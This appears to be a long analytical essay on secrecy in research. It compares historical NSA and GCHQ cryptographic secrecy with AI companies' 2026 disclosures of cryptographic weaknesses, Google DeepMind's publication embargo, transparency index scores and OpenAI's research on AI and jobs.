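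Outsiders in the 1970s could see that the tables were not random and that nobody would explain them. Some suspected that NSA had planted a secret weakness. Studying the tables' structure could not settle the question, because a table hardened against an unknown attack and a table with a hidden trapdoor would both have looked non-random. A US Senate committee investigated and cleared NSA of tampering in 1978, but it published only a summary of the classified inquiry, and the suspicion continued.

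The critics had a better case about the length of the key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University argued in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could try all 2⁵⁶ keys in about a day. NSA had pressed IBM for a shorter key, according to the agency's own declassified history. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Outsiders could check that a shorter key made DES easier to break by trying every key, but they could not check that NSA had also strengthened the cipher against an attack that was then secret.

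The secrecy harmed people who designed ciphers without knowing the secret. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher named FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir showed that an attacker could break its eight-round version with at most a few thousand chosen messages. NSA may have counted weak foreign ciphers as a benefit. IBM's designers knew the secret, but they do not seem to have prepared DES for linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that needs fewer messages. The Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published that attack in 1993.

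### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in an internal paper that they could in principle do without one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

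Cocks's method is a special case of the one now known as RSA. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product n together with a number e. A sender encrypts a message m, and the recipient decrypts it, as follows:

c = mᵉ mod n, m = cᵈ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The number d is easy to work out for someone who knows p and q, and apparently very hard for anyone else. With p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The recipient computes 31⁷, which leaves a remainder of 4. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and anyone who could factor n could read the messages.

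Diffie and Hellman published the general idea in November 1976, along with a key-agreement method that matched Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found RSA in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

| Discovery | Known inside | Published by others | Acknowledged by insiders | Lag until publication | Lag until acknowledgement |
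|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | about 16 years | about 20 years |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | December 1997 | 6 years 10 months | 27 years 11 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | 1977 | December 1997 | about 4 years | 24 years 1 month |
| Key agreement | January 1974 | November 1976 | December 1997 | 2 years 10 months | 23 years 11 months |

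The delay before publication matters more for what people could do. Online shopping came to depend on public-key methods in the mid-1990s, and if academics had not rediscovered them, the public would have had to wait for GCHQ to release them. Trust is affected by how long GCHQ took to acknowledge its work. Anyone who tried in 1990 to judge how far ahead government cryptographers were would have underestimated them, because the best evidence was still secret.

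### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

RSA and newer methods based on elliptic curves still protect much of the internet. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST has issued replacement standards, called post-quantum cryptography, that use different mathematics. Until late 2026, most organisations treated the switch as a project for the next decade.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, so no software patch can remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies will move their own systems to the new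 standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't calculate the publication lag as they can for the DES and GCHQ discoveries. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

On 2 December, NSA and two other agencies had already confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, the agencies had concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reported that NSA alone called the discoveries a "significant threat". NSA also urged the operators of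 the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. A flaw can be serious in the long run without being urgent for most people, but the two messages were easy to read as contradictory. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

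Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest confirmation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he told journalists to ask NSA who had made the discovery. NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. In its own notice, NCSC called for urgent action within its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

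The British confirmation is valuable because the NCSC has no commercial interest in the companies' reputation. But it works closely with the NSA, and nobody has published anything an independent cryptographer could check.

### What outsiders could work out

The public had heard rumours before any official spoke. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) described a weekend of speculation that began when an Anthropic engineer shared a link to an expert group's unpublished statement. Elon Musk repeated a rumour that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048, the version of RSA with a 2,048-bit n. On Monday, 30 November, Germany's information security agency announced that it was examining that claim. This suggests that the Americans had not briefed the agency, although it might have had to keep quiet even if it knew the answer.

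The unpublished statement concerned something else. That same Monday, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) explain in *Feds* that the company had first shown its results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government. It said they had no practical consequences for today's systems. Two days after publication, the NSA issued its warning without saying whether it referred to the same work. NIST (2026) then assessed the results "reported by Anthropic", a phrase that could also refer to either story, and expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards.

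The best technical clue was a list in NSA's guidance of encryption methods that operators of sensitive systems should find and remove, including some that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. According to Matishak and Martin, the agency did not describe these methods as broken, and it does not currently approve any of them for such systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the discovery might affect 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source he considered reliable. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports both claims. It also reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. No official has confirmed these claims.

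The *Financial Times* reported, on the word of two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays this report and adds that there was no public evidence of a danger to the private keys of Bitcoin wallets. Outsiders could compare the claim with public results, but only up to a point. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude, the company's AI, to factor an 896-bit RSA number, as Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes. For the best published factoring method, the work grows roughly as

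exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

By this rule of thumb, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number is about a billion times as hard as a 1,024-bit one. More computers would not make up that difference, so an attack on RSA-2048 would have required a new idea. The formula cannot rule out that somebody had one, and the public depended on two anonymous people for reassurance that nobody did.

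Investors in cryptocurrencies, which rely on elliptic curves to prove ownership, reacted before the details were available. Bitcoin fell 29%, from a peak of $61,243 on 1 December to $43,303 on 5 December, according to the price chart in Berkowitz (2026), *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*. The chart ends at 6 a.m. New York time on the day of the joint statement, so the government's warning and the rumours probably contributed more to the fall than what the companies said. The fall also doesn't measure how dangerous investors thought the discovery was. Berkowitz calls the crash one of the largest liquidation events in the history of cryptocurrencies, and in a liquidation, lenders and exchanges sell the holdings of people who borrowed to invest, whatever those people believe. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, describes the episode as part of a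 pattern of alarm around AI breakthroughs. If the pattern continues, people may pay less attention to a warning that requires them to act at once.

Weeks earlier, in October, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) had discussed a blogger's observation that cryptography was missing from OpenAI's list of 376 mathematical papers. Inferring secrecy from that absence resembles Flyorov's reasoning about the missing fission articles and has the same weakness, because OpenAI might have found something and withheld it, tried and failed, or not tried. Birch looked for public evidence of progress against the cryptography in common use and found some, but "not yet where it matters most".

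Outsiders also cannot tell whether NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which Soghoian considers the underlying question. NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret because it was useful against foreign ciphers, and it would have had the same motive here. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is evidence that NSA did not know, but the NCSC may not know everything that NSA knows.

### The results that companies published

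Google DeepMind handled a related discovery differently a month earlier. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make 1,024-bit RSA easier to attack. One makes it easier to forge a digital signature, and the other makes it easier to factor keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the reduction in computing costs at 3.5-fold and the number of queries needed for a single forgery at four billion. At a thousand queries a second, that would take about 46 days.

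The owner of an old device could learn from this announcement whether the device was at risk, roughly what an attack would cost, and what to do about it. The December joint statement covers only what to do. But DeepMind had an easier decision, because anyone still using 1,024-bit keys had already had well over a decade to change. NIST had told American agencies to stop signing with them by the end of 2013.

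In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on two algorithms. Neither attack endangered a system in use. One of the algorithms was HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. Birch reports that the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸ for the smallest test version, a factor of 67 million, and that HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. Publishing the attack removed a bad candidate before anyone depended on it.

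Each decision to publish or withhold was sensible on its own, but together they misled outsiders. The companies published attacks on an unfinished scheme, a weakened test version of a cipher, outdated keys and a theoretical problem with lattices, but withheld the attacks on cryptography in current use. A careful reader of the published work in mid-November would have concluded that AI did not yet threaten anything important, when the companies may already have known otherwise.

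### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers' standard practice for flaws that endanger people is coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells those who must repair the flaw, then publishes the details once a repair is available or a deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline matters because the maker of a faulty product would often prefer to fix it slowly or not at all.

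A delay of this kind is justified if the people who know can use the time to make a repair, and if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw first. The second condition depends on how fast others are working. If rival groups would rediscover a flaw at an average rate of r times a year, the chance that at least one does so within T years is

1 − e^(−rT).

If other researchers take an average of 16 years to rediscover a secret finding, as long as it took for differential cryptanalysis, the chance that they will do so over the next year is about 6%. If they take an average of one year, the chance is 63%. Two companies reported weaknesses within the same few months, which suggests the higher figure, although they have not said that they found the same weakness, and they may be well ahead of everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves noted that American companies are not the only ones doing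 research.

The first condition is harder to meet than it would be for a software flaw. A program usually has one maker, but many websites, banks and manufacturers use the same cryptographic algorithms, and nobody can brief them all in confidence. They can repair this flaw without understanding it, because the replacement standards already exist and the advice to adopt them is the same whatever the method of attack. There is therefore good reason to keep the methods secret for now, since doing so hinders defenders little and could slow attackers considerably.

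It is a much weaker reason to withhold the names of the algorithms. An organisation with a thousand systems cannot replace them all at once and needs to know which to replace first. Soghoian fears a rushed and expensive upgrade that could itself knock out important systems. Naming an algorithm has a real drawback, because it would give attackers a hint, and Bostrom's warning about drawing attention to a danger applies here. But Whitehouse expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security", and foreign intelligence agencies can read NSA's list as closely as Valsorda did. Withholding the names mostly leaves those with fewer experts guessing. The NCSC and NSA may know of some reason why a name alone would be dangerous, but they have not given one.

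Delaying publication also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, as the NSA has warned. New cryptography protects future messages, but an organisation can only limit the damage from exposure of its old ones, and to do that it must know which ones are at risk.

The joint statement contains no date for publishing more. If the companies wait until everyone has switched, it could take years, since President Trump's order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035. Government control may also outlast any technical need for it. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that NSA had already halted the companies' cryptographic research with AI and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. He would prefer that officials brief independent cryptographers and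 let them speak publicly, and that NIST speak for the government instead of NSA. Cryptographers who were free to disagree could tell the public whether the official reassurance is sound without revealing how the attacks work, which no one was in a position to do for the critics of DES.

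## Google DeepMind's embargo and how much AI companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI told the public in December 2026 that they were withholding something. Companies usually give outsiders no such notice when an internal review delays or refuses a paper. The best-documented review of this kind is at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a *Financial Times* article of 1 April 2025, for which seven current and former research scientists described the rules.

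### The rules at Google DeepMind

Google used to publish its most valuable AI research freely. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and released ChatGPT in 2022, and investors began to worry that Google had lost its lead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, and the combined lab built Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT.

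Google DeepMind now holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. According to the newspaper extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer work today. DeepMind also reviewed papers before the merger, but the newspaper's sources described the new process as slower and stricter.

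Some papers are never published, as ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* notes in its summary. Three former researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use and results that made Gemini look bad beside other models. A current employee said that DeepMind had stopped research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, and that it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions both allegations.

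DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company added that researchers had been frustrated by spending time on papers that it would later refuse for competitive reasons. The person said that researchers would now learn sooner whether they could publish, and that the laboratory still published hundreds of papers a year, as joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides* also recounts. The same person denied that DeepMind blocks papers on security flaws, saying it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

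An earlier paper supports that denial. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, sometimes stopped and printed passages from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 of queries. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. DeepMind was therefore willing to embarrass a competitor in 2023, but the paper is only weak evidence of what its reviewers would have allowed in 2025.

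The evidence for the embargo is fairly strong, because several people described the stricter process and the company defended its changes instead of denying them. The evidence about the blocked papers is weaker, because it comes mainly from one anonymous employee and nobody outside the company can read the papers to see whether a reviewer might have rejected them for poor methods.

The company's explanation for the changes is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a researcher who learns early that a paper will be refused may never run the experiment. That saves the researcher time, but it means that even the company doesn't learn the result.

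### What the embargo and the refusals cost

A six-month embargo can leave outsiders behind by a factor of two or more in a fast-moving field, but with most "strategic" papers they mainly miss a better way to build models. Someone who shares Bostrom's worry about a close race might welcome the delay, since it slows the companies that would copy the method. The delay limits knowledge of risk mostly indirectly, because a new training method is evidence about how fast models will improve, and governments get that evidence late.

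Refusing unflattering comparisons does more damage. Suppose that Gemini beats a rival in a share w of all the comparisons that the laboratory runs. The laboratory publishes every favourable result but only a share q of the unfavourable ones. The proportion of published comparisons that favour Gemini is then

w / (w + (1 − w) × q).

If Gemini wins half the comparisons and the laboratory publishes every win but only one in five losses, 83% of the published results favour Gemini. Doubling the amount of research would not change that figure, so publishing hundreds of papers a year does not reduce this bias. Readers could correct for it if they knew what share of losses was published, but only the company knows that.

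Outsiders can repeat some of the missing comparisons on the released versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, but not those that require an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed. Those are often the most important tests for severe risks.

The number of papers a laboratory publishes is also a poor answer to concerns about the embargo. Iaria and colleagues found that after 1914, scientists suffered most from losing access to the top 1% of papers. In AI, a single paper introduced the transformer. A laboratory could publish hundreds of ordinary papers a year and still withhold the few that others most need.

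Critics of the policy have mostly worried about its effect on innovation. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that the policy would stifle progress in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Start-ups benefit from free research by larger companies, so the complaint is partly self-interested.

The rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the laboratory was gaining about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12, according to Zeki, a firm that tracks scientists' careers. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have made the laboratory less appealing. The two changes happened at about the same time, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other. A quarter of the people who left in the previous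 year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which both also withhold research. Pay, or a belief that the other companies were ahead, could explain the departures just as well.

Google has also been late with safety information unrelated to the embargo. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without details of its safety tests, and published a short document describing the model about three weeks later. That delay was far shorter than the six-month embargo, but people were already using the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking an international pledge on safe development.

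### Public statements about extinction

According to a claim attributed to a former spokesperson in September 2026, DeepMind stayed silent about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Taken literally, this is wrong. Demis Hassabis, who leads the laboratory, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, both signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ibrahim was still discussing the subject in an August interview with Fortune (2026).

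In April 2025, the same week as the *Financial Times* article, DeepMind's researchers published a long paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. Fortune (2025) reported that the paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and called it plausible that such AI would exist by 2030.

A narrower version of the accusation could still be true. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who helped write DeepMind's public messages after the release of ChatGPT, left in late 2025 to campaign for restraints on the industry. "I only told half the story," he told TIME. He spoke on the record and had direct knowledge, though he now has a cause to promote. His remark is about the balance of the company's publicity and is not evidence that DeepMind suppressed research on extinction.

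DeepMind had distanced itself from the subject at least once before. In 2022 Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher there, and colleagues at Oxford published a paper arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The company said it had no part in the work, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. Hutter also held a university post in Australia, so the company may simply have been correcting the record about who had employed him for the research.

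These examples fit a company that discusses the dangers of future AI fairly freely but is more guarded about defects in its own products. This makes commercial sense, because a warning about AI in 2030 applies equally to every developer, whereas a finding that Gemini is less safe than GPT-4 gives customers a reason to buy from OpenAI.

### Counting start-ups' papers

Google DeepMind's rules alone do not show that AI companies in general are publishing less. *Who is leading in AI?*, a 2023 analysis of industry research, found that among the leading companies, Google and Microsoft had published the most papers and received the most citations since 2010. The count for Google did not include DeepMind. A few large companies thus produced much of the industry's public research, and a change in their publishing habits could matter more than anything hundreds of smaller firms do.

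In July 2026, Ioannidis and colleagues released a preprint on the smaller firms. They searched for scientific papers from 317 highly valued AI start-ups and found 2,077. More than half of the firms had published none. Together, the start-ups accounted for about one in 1,000 of the AI papers published in 2025.

The firms averaged between six and seven papers each, but hardly any published close to that number. More than half published none, so the rest must have averaged at least 13.

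John Ioannidis, who studies how reliable scientific research is, has made a similar argument about medicine. In 2015 he pointed out that Theranos, a blood-testing company worth billions of dollars, had published almost nothing in medical journals. Journalists later revealed that its technology did not work. The lack of papers was a useful warning because Theranos made a scientific claim that only published data could support. It is also reasonable to look for papers when an AI start-up claims that its product diagnoses disease or that its model is unusually safe.

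The number of AI companies that have published no papers is a less useful test of whether the industry is hiding what it knows about risk, because many AI start-ups build products on models that other companies trained. A firm that sells invoice-sorting software may have no papers because it has done no research, in which case the public isn't missing any knowledge about dangerous AI.

The count also leaves out Google, whose DeepMind laboratory alone reports hundreds of papers a year. If DeepMind published 400 a year, it would match the start-ups' total in just over five years. Leaving Google out makes sense in a study of start-ups, but it means the result can't represent AI companies as a whole.

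Also missing are blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies publish much of their safety research. Anthropic used its own website to announce its attacks on HAWK and a weakened cipher, and companies usually describe their tests for dangerous abilities in the reports they release with new models. Someone who read only journals and conference papers would miss much of what is public about frontier models.

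Formal papers are still worth counting separately. A company decides what goes into a blog post and when it appears, and no independent referee can insist on missing data. Peer review is imperfect, but it gives someone outside the company a chance to object before publication. The count by Ioannidis and colleagues is therefore better evidence of how much independent checking occurs than of how much companies disclose.

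A low share of AI papers in 2025 also doesn't show by itself that companies have withdrawn from publishing, because their share may always have been low. Even a falling share would be ambiguous. If a company published 100 papers every year while the number of AI papers worldwide doubled, its share would halve although it had become no more secretive. Detecting a withdrawal would require following the same firms over time and comparing the number of papers they publish with the number of researchers they employ.

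### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Another way to look for a withdrawal is to check what companies disclose in any form. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It covers 100 items of information, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power the developer used and how people use the model, and gives a developer one point for each item it discloses adequately.

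The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the 2025 score as evidence that the industry is withholding key information, but much of the 18-point fall has other causes.

The set of companies in the index changed between the two years. Five developers that had averaged about 63 points in 2024 dropped out, including the open project BigCode, which had scored 85. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined, and averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from about 55 to 49, while the overall average fell 18.

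Even that smaller figure combines large changes in opposite directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The eight companies other than IBM fell by about 11 points on average. Among the companies that matter most for frontier risk, Anthropic fell from 51 to 46, Google from 47 to 41 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

The 2025 edition also added questions about how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor that use. If these questions are harder to satisfy, a company could lose points while still disclosing everything it had before. The new questions could easily account for a drop of five or six points, like Anthropic's or Google's, but OpenAI's 14-point drop is harder to explain that way.

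The 2024 score was also high partly because of how the survey was conducted. That year the researchers invited companies to submit reports about themselves, and companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 items. Without those disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 41, close to the averages for the years before and after. Companies seem willing to disclose a good deal when someone asks them and publishes a ranking, but they may not continue to do so.

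Companies earned 32% of the available points on the index's risk items in 2025, so about two-thirds of what the researchers thought a company should disclose about risk was missing or inadequate. The 32% figure is the most relevant in the index to shared understanding, and it doesn't depend on comparing years. A company would score the same whether it withheld the missing information or had never done the tests.

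The total score is a weaker guide to risk. Every item counts equally, so a company can make up for disclosing nothing about a dangerous ability by describing its energy use. IBM has the best score, but it does not build the most capable models, and its openness adds little to what is known about the most severe dangers. The index also rates companies on their flagship products, so a developer could receive full marks while keeping a far more powerful model for internal use.

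### Which safety questions companies write about

Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025 and came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers identified 1,178 papers, about one in eight, that dealt with safety or reliability.

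The companies' safety papers increasingly concerned testing and aligning models before release. Aligning a model means training it to behave as its developers intend. The companies paid less attention over time to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. The study found large gaps in research on AI in medicine and finance, on misinformation, on false statements by models, on copyright, and on features that make a product persuasive or addictive.

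This is hard to reconcile with a general withdrawal from safety research. Companies were writing more of the papers that outsiders need on the dangers that most concern people who fear losing control of advanced AI. The gaps are in subjects where a finding could expose a company to lawsuits or put off its customers. Commercial caution is one explanation. Another is that the people who join these companies' safety teams care most about the risks of future models and choose their subjects accordingly.

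Universities can't easily fill the gaps, because the companies hold the evidence. A researcher studying whether a chatbot makes some people dependent on it, for example, would want to follow real users for several months. Outsiders mostly have to rely on scattered incident reports, old or heavily summarised conversation records, and their own experiments with public models. The study recommends giving outside researchers structured access to data from AI systems in use, which would help most with the questions companies publish least about.

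A gap in the published papers may mean that a company withheld a finding, as in the complaint about OpenAI's economists, or that it never studied the question. Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. There was no earlier series of papers on addictive chatbots, so their absence is much weaker evidence of secrecy.

The study also cannot measure the effect of DeepMind's embargo, because it covers papers only up to March 2025, the month before the embargo became public. Its count would miss any paper then being held for six months under the embargo, and would never include a paper that DeepMind had refused to publish.

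Reports from outside evaluators could reveal some of what company papers omit, but companies have tried to restrict those too. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators may publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

Each company could report once a year how many papers its researchers had submitted for internal review and how many it had approved, delayed or refused, with separate totals for safety research and for comparisons with competitors. Readers could then estimate the missing figure, q, the share of unfavourable results that reaches the public, and the totals would reveal no trade secrets. The count would have to start with proposals instead of finished papers, because otherwise a company could lower its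 number of refusals by discouraging researchers before they write a paper.

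## OpenAI's economic research and unwelcome results

Google DeepMind's critics object to its reluctance to publish papers that make its models look bad, and OpenAI's critics have a similar complaint about its research on jobs. OpenAI has records of how people use ChatGPT at work, so its economists may notice signs of disruption before anyone else. A finding that AI is putting people out of work would help governments prepare, but could also turn customers and politicians against the company.

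### Complaints from former staff

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and later advised its leaders on preparing for artificial general intelligence. He resigned in October 2024 and gave his reasons in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its output from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and he could not say which reason mattered most.

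Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, summarised this as a complaint about increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say. Brundage's own account is milder. He describes a burdensome review but does not allege that OpenAI refused a paper because of its conclusion. Meyer also recalls a dispute over a paper's content, in which chief executive Sam Altman criticised board member Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly faulted the company.

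OpenAI's economists were on Brundage's team until he left, when they moved to Ronnie Chatterji, whom OpenAI (2024) had just named its first chief economist. Chatterji reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane became known for political damage control. This puts the economists under an executive responsible for the company's public standing, though it is not evidence that he has stopped a paper.

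In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on AI's economic harms and that at least two economic researchers had left in frustration. One of them, Tom Cunningham, resigned that September. In a parting message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Other coverage used stronger wording, including Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, which referred to a propaganda arm. Cunningham's phrase is a weaker charge, since a team can do advocacy with true findings.

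Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. Because the company puts AI into the world, he argued, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". An economist could read this as a request to offer remedies along with bad news, or as a hint to publish less of it. OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. A larger team could still publish a biased selection of its results.

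METR's *Tom Cunningham*, a staff page at his new employer, confirms his old job at OpenAI. Brundage published his complaint under his own name, and WIRED saw Kwon's memo. But the claim that OpenAI withheld results because they were unwelcome is still an allegation by anonymous sources, and none of eWeek, Landymore or Gizmodo names a study that the company blocked. An outside economist, also anonymous, told WIRED that OpenAI increasingly published work that glorified its technology. Landymore finds a September 2025 report on how people use ChatGPT suspiciously glowing, yet Cunningham had co-written research on that subject. The dispute is therefore probably more about which studies OpenAI chose to run and release than about the honesty of any one of them.

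### What OpenAI has published on jobs since

OpenAI has since published some unwelcome estimates about jobs, which shows that it is not hiding all bad news on the subject. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 American occupations, which employ about 148 million people, into four groups. About 18% of the jobs, or 27 million, have a relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% are in occupations where employment may fall although people remain necessary. A further 12% are in occupations where AI could increase employment, and the other 46% will probably change less.

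The sorting depends on whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person must still do some of it, and whether lower prices would create enough new demand. Economists measure the last of these by elasticity, the percentage rise in demand for each 1% fall in price. Suppose that AI reduces both the price of a service and the labour needed for each unit by 10%. If the elasticity is e, employment becomes

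0.9 × (1 + 0.1e)

times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.4 employment falls by about 6%, and with 1.6 it rises by about 4%.

Richmond took the elasticities from GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, and calls them rough indicators. For teachers, the model gave between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study in Wisconsin had found 0.72. A lower elasticity implies larger job losses, so if the model's estimate was too low, it overstated AI's harm to jobs.

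The presentation is more reassuring than the numbers. Richmond warns that the categories are "not job-loss forecasts", and a heading in OpenAI's web summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), says that early evidence does not show a simple pattern of displacement. The caution is fair, because the method estimates where pressure could appear and doesn't count people who have lost work. OpenAI extended the method to the European Union in June with *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity*.

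Later reports focus on how jobs might broaden. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of users' work-related messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) added that some of these tasks become a regular part of how people use AI. But if a marketer uses ChatGPT to design a brochure, a designer may have lost a commission, and ChatGPT's records would show only the marketer's new skill.

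Research on freelancers can measure such losses more directly. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* reported that freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new AI software appeared in 2022. In November 2026 OpenAI and the freelancing platform Upwork published their own study. Its summary, in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, mentions "shifting demand", new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Shifting demand can include losses, but the summary gives no figures for losses or gains.

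OpenAI has also made it easier for outsiders to do their own research. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs among the subjects the company's economists study and acknowledges that a small team inside an AI company cannot be the only source of truth. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), also from OpenAI, released data on consumers' use of ChatGPT for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Outsiders can use these data to study questions the company might prefer to avoid, unless answering them requires more detailed records.

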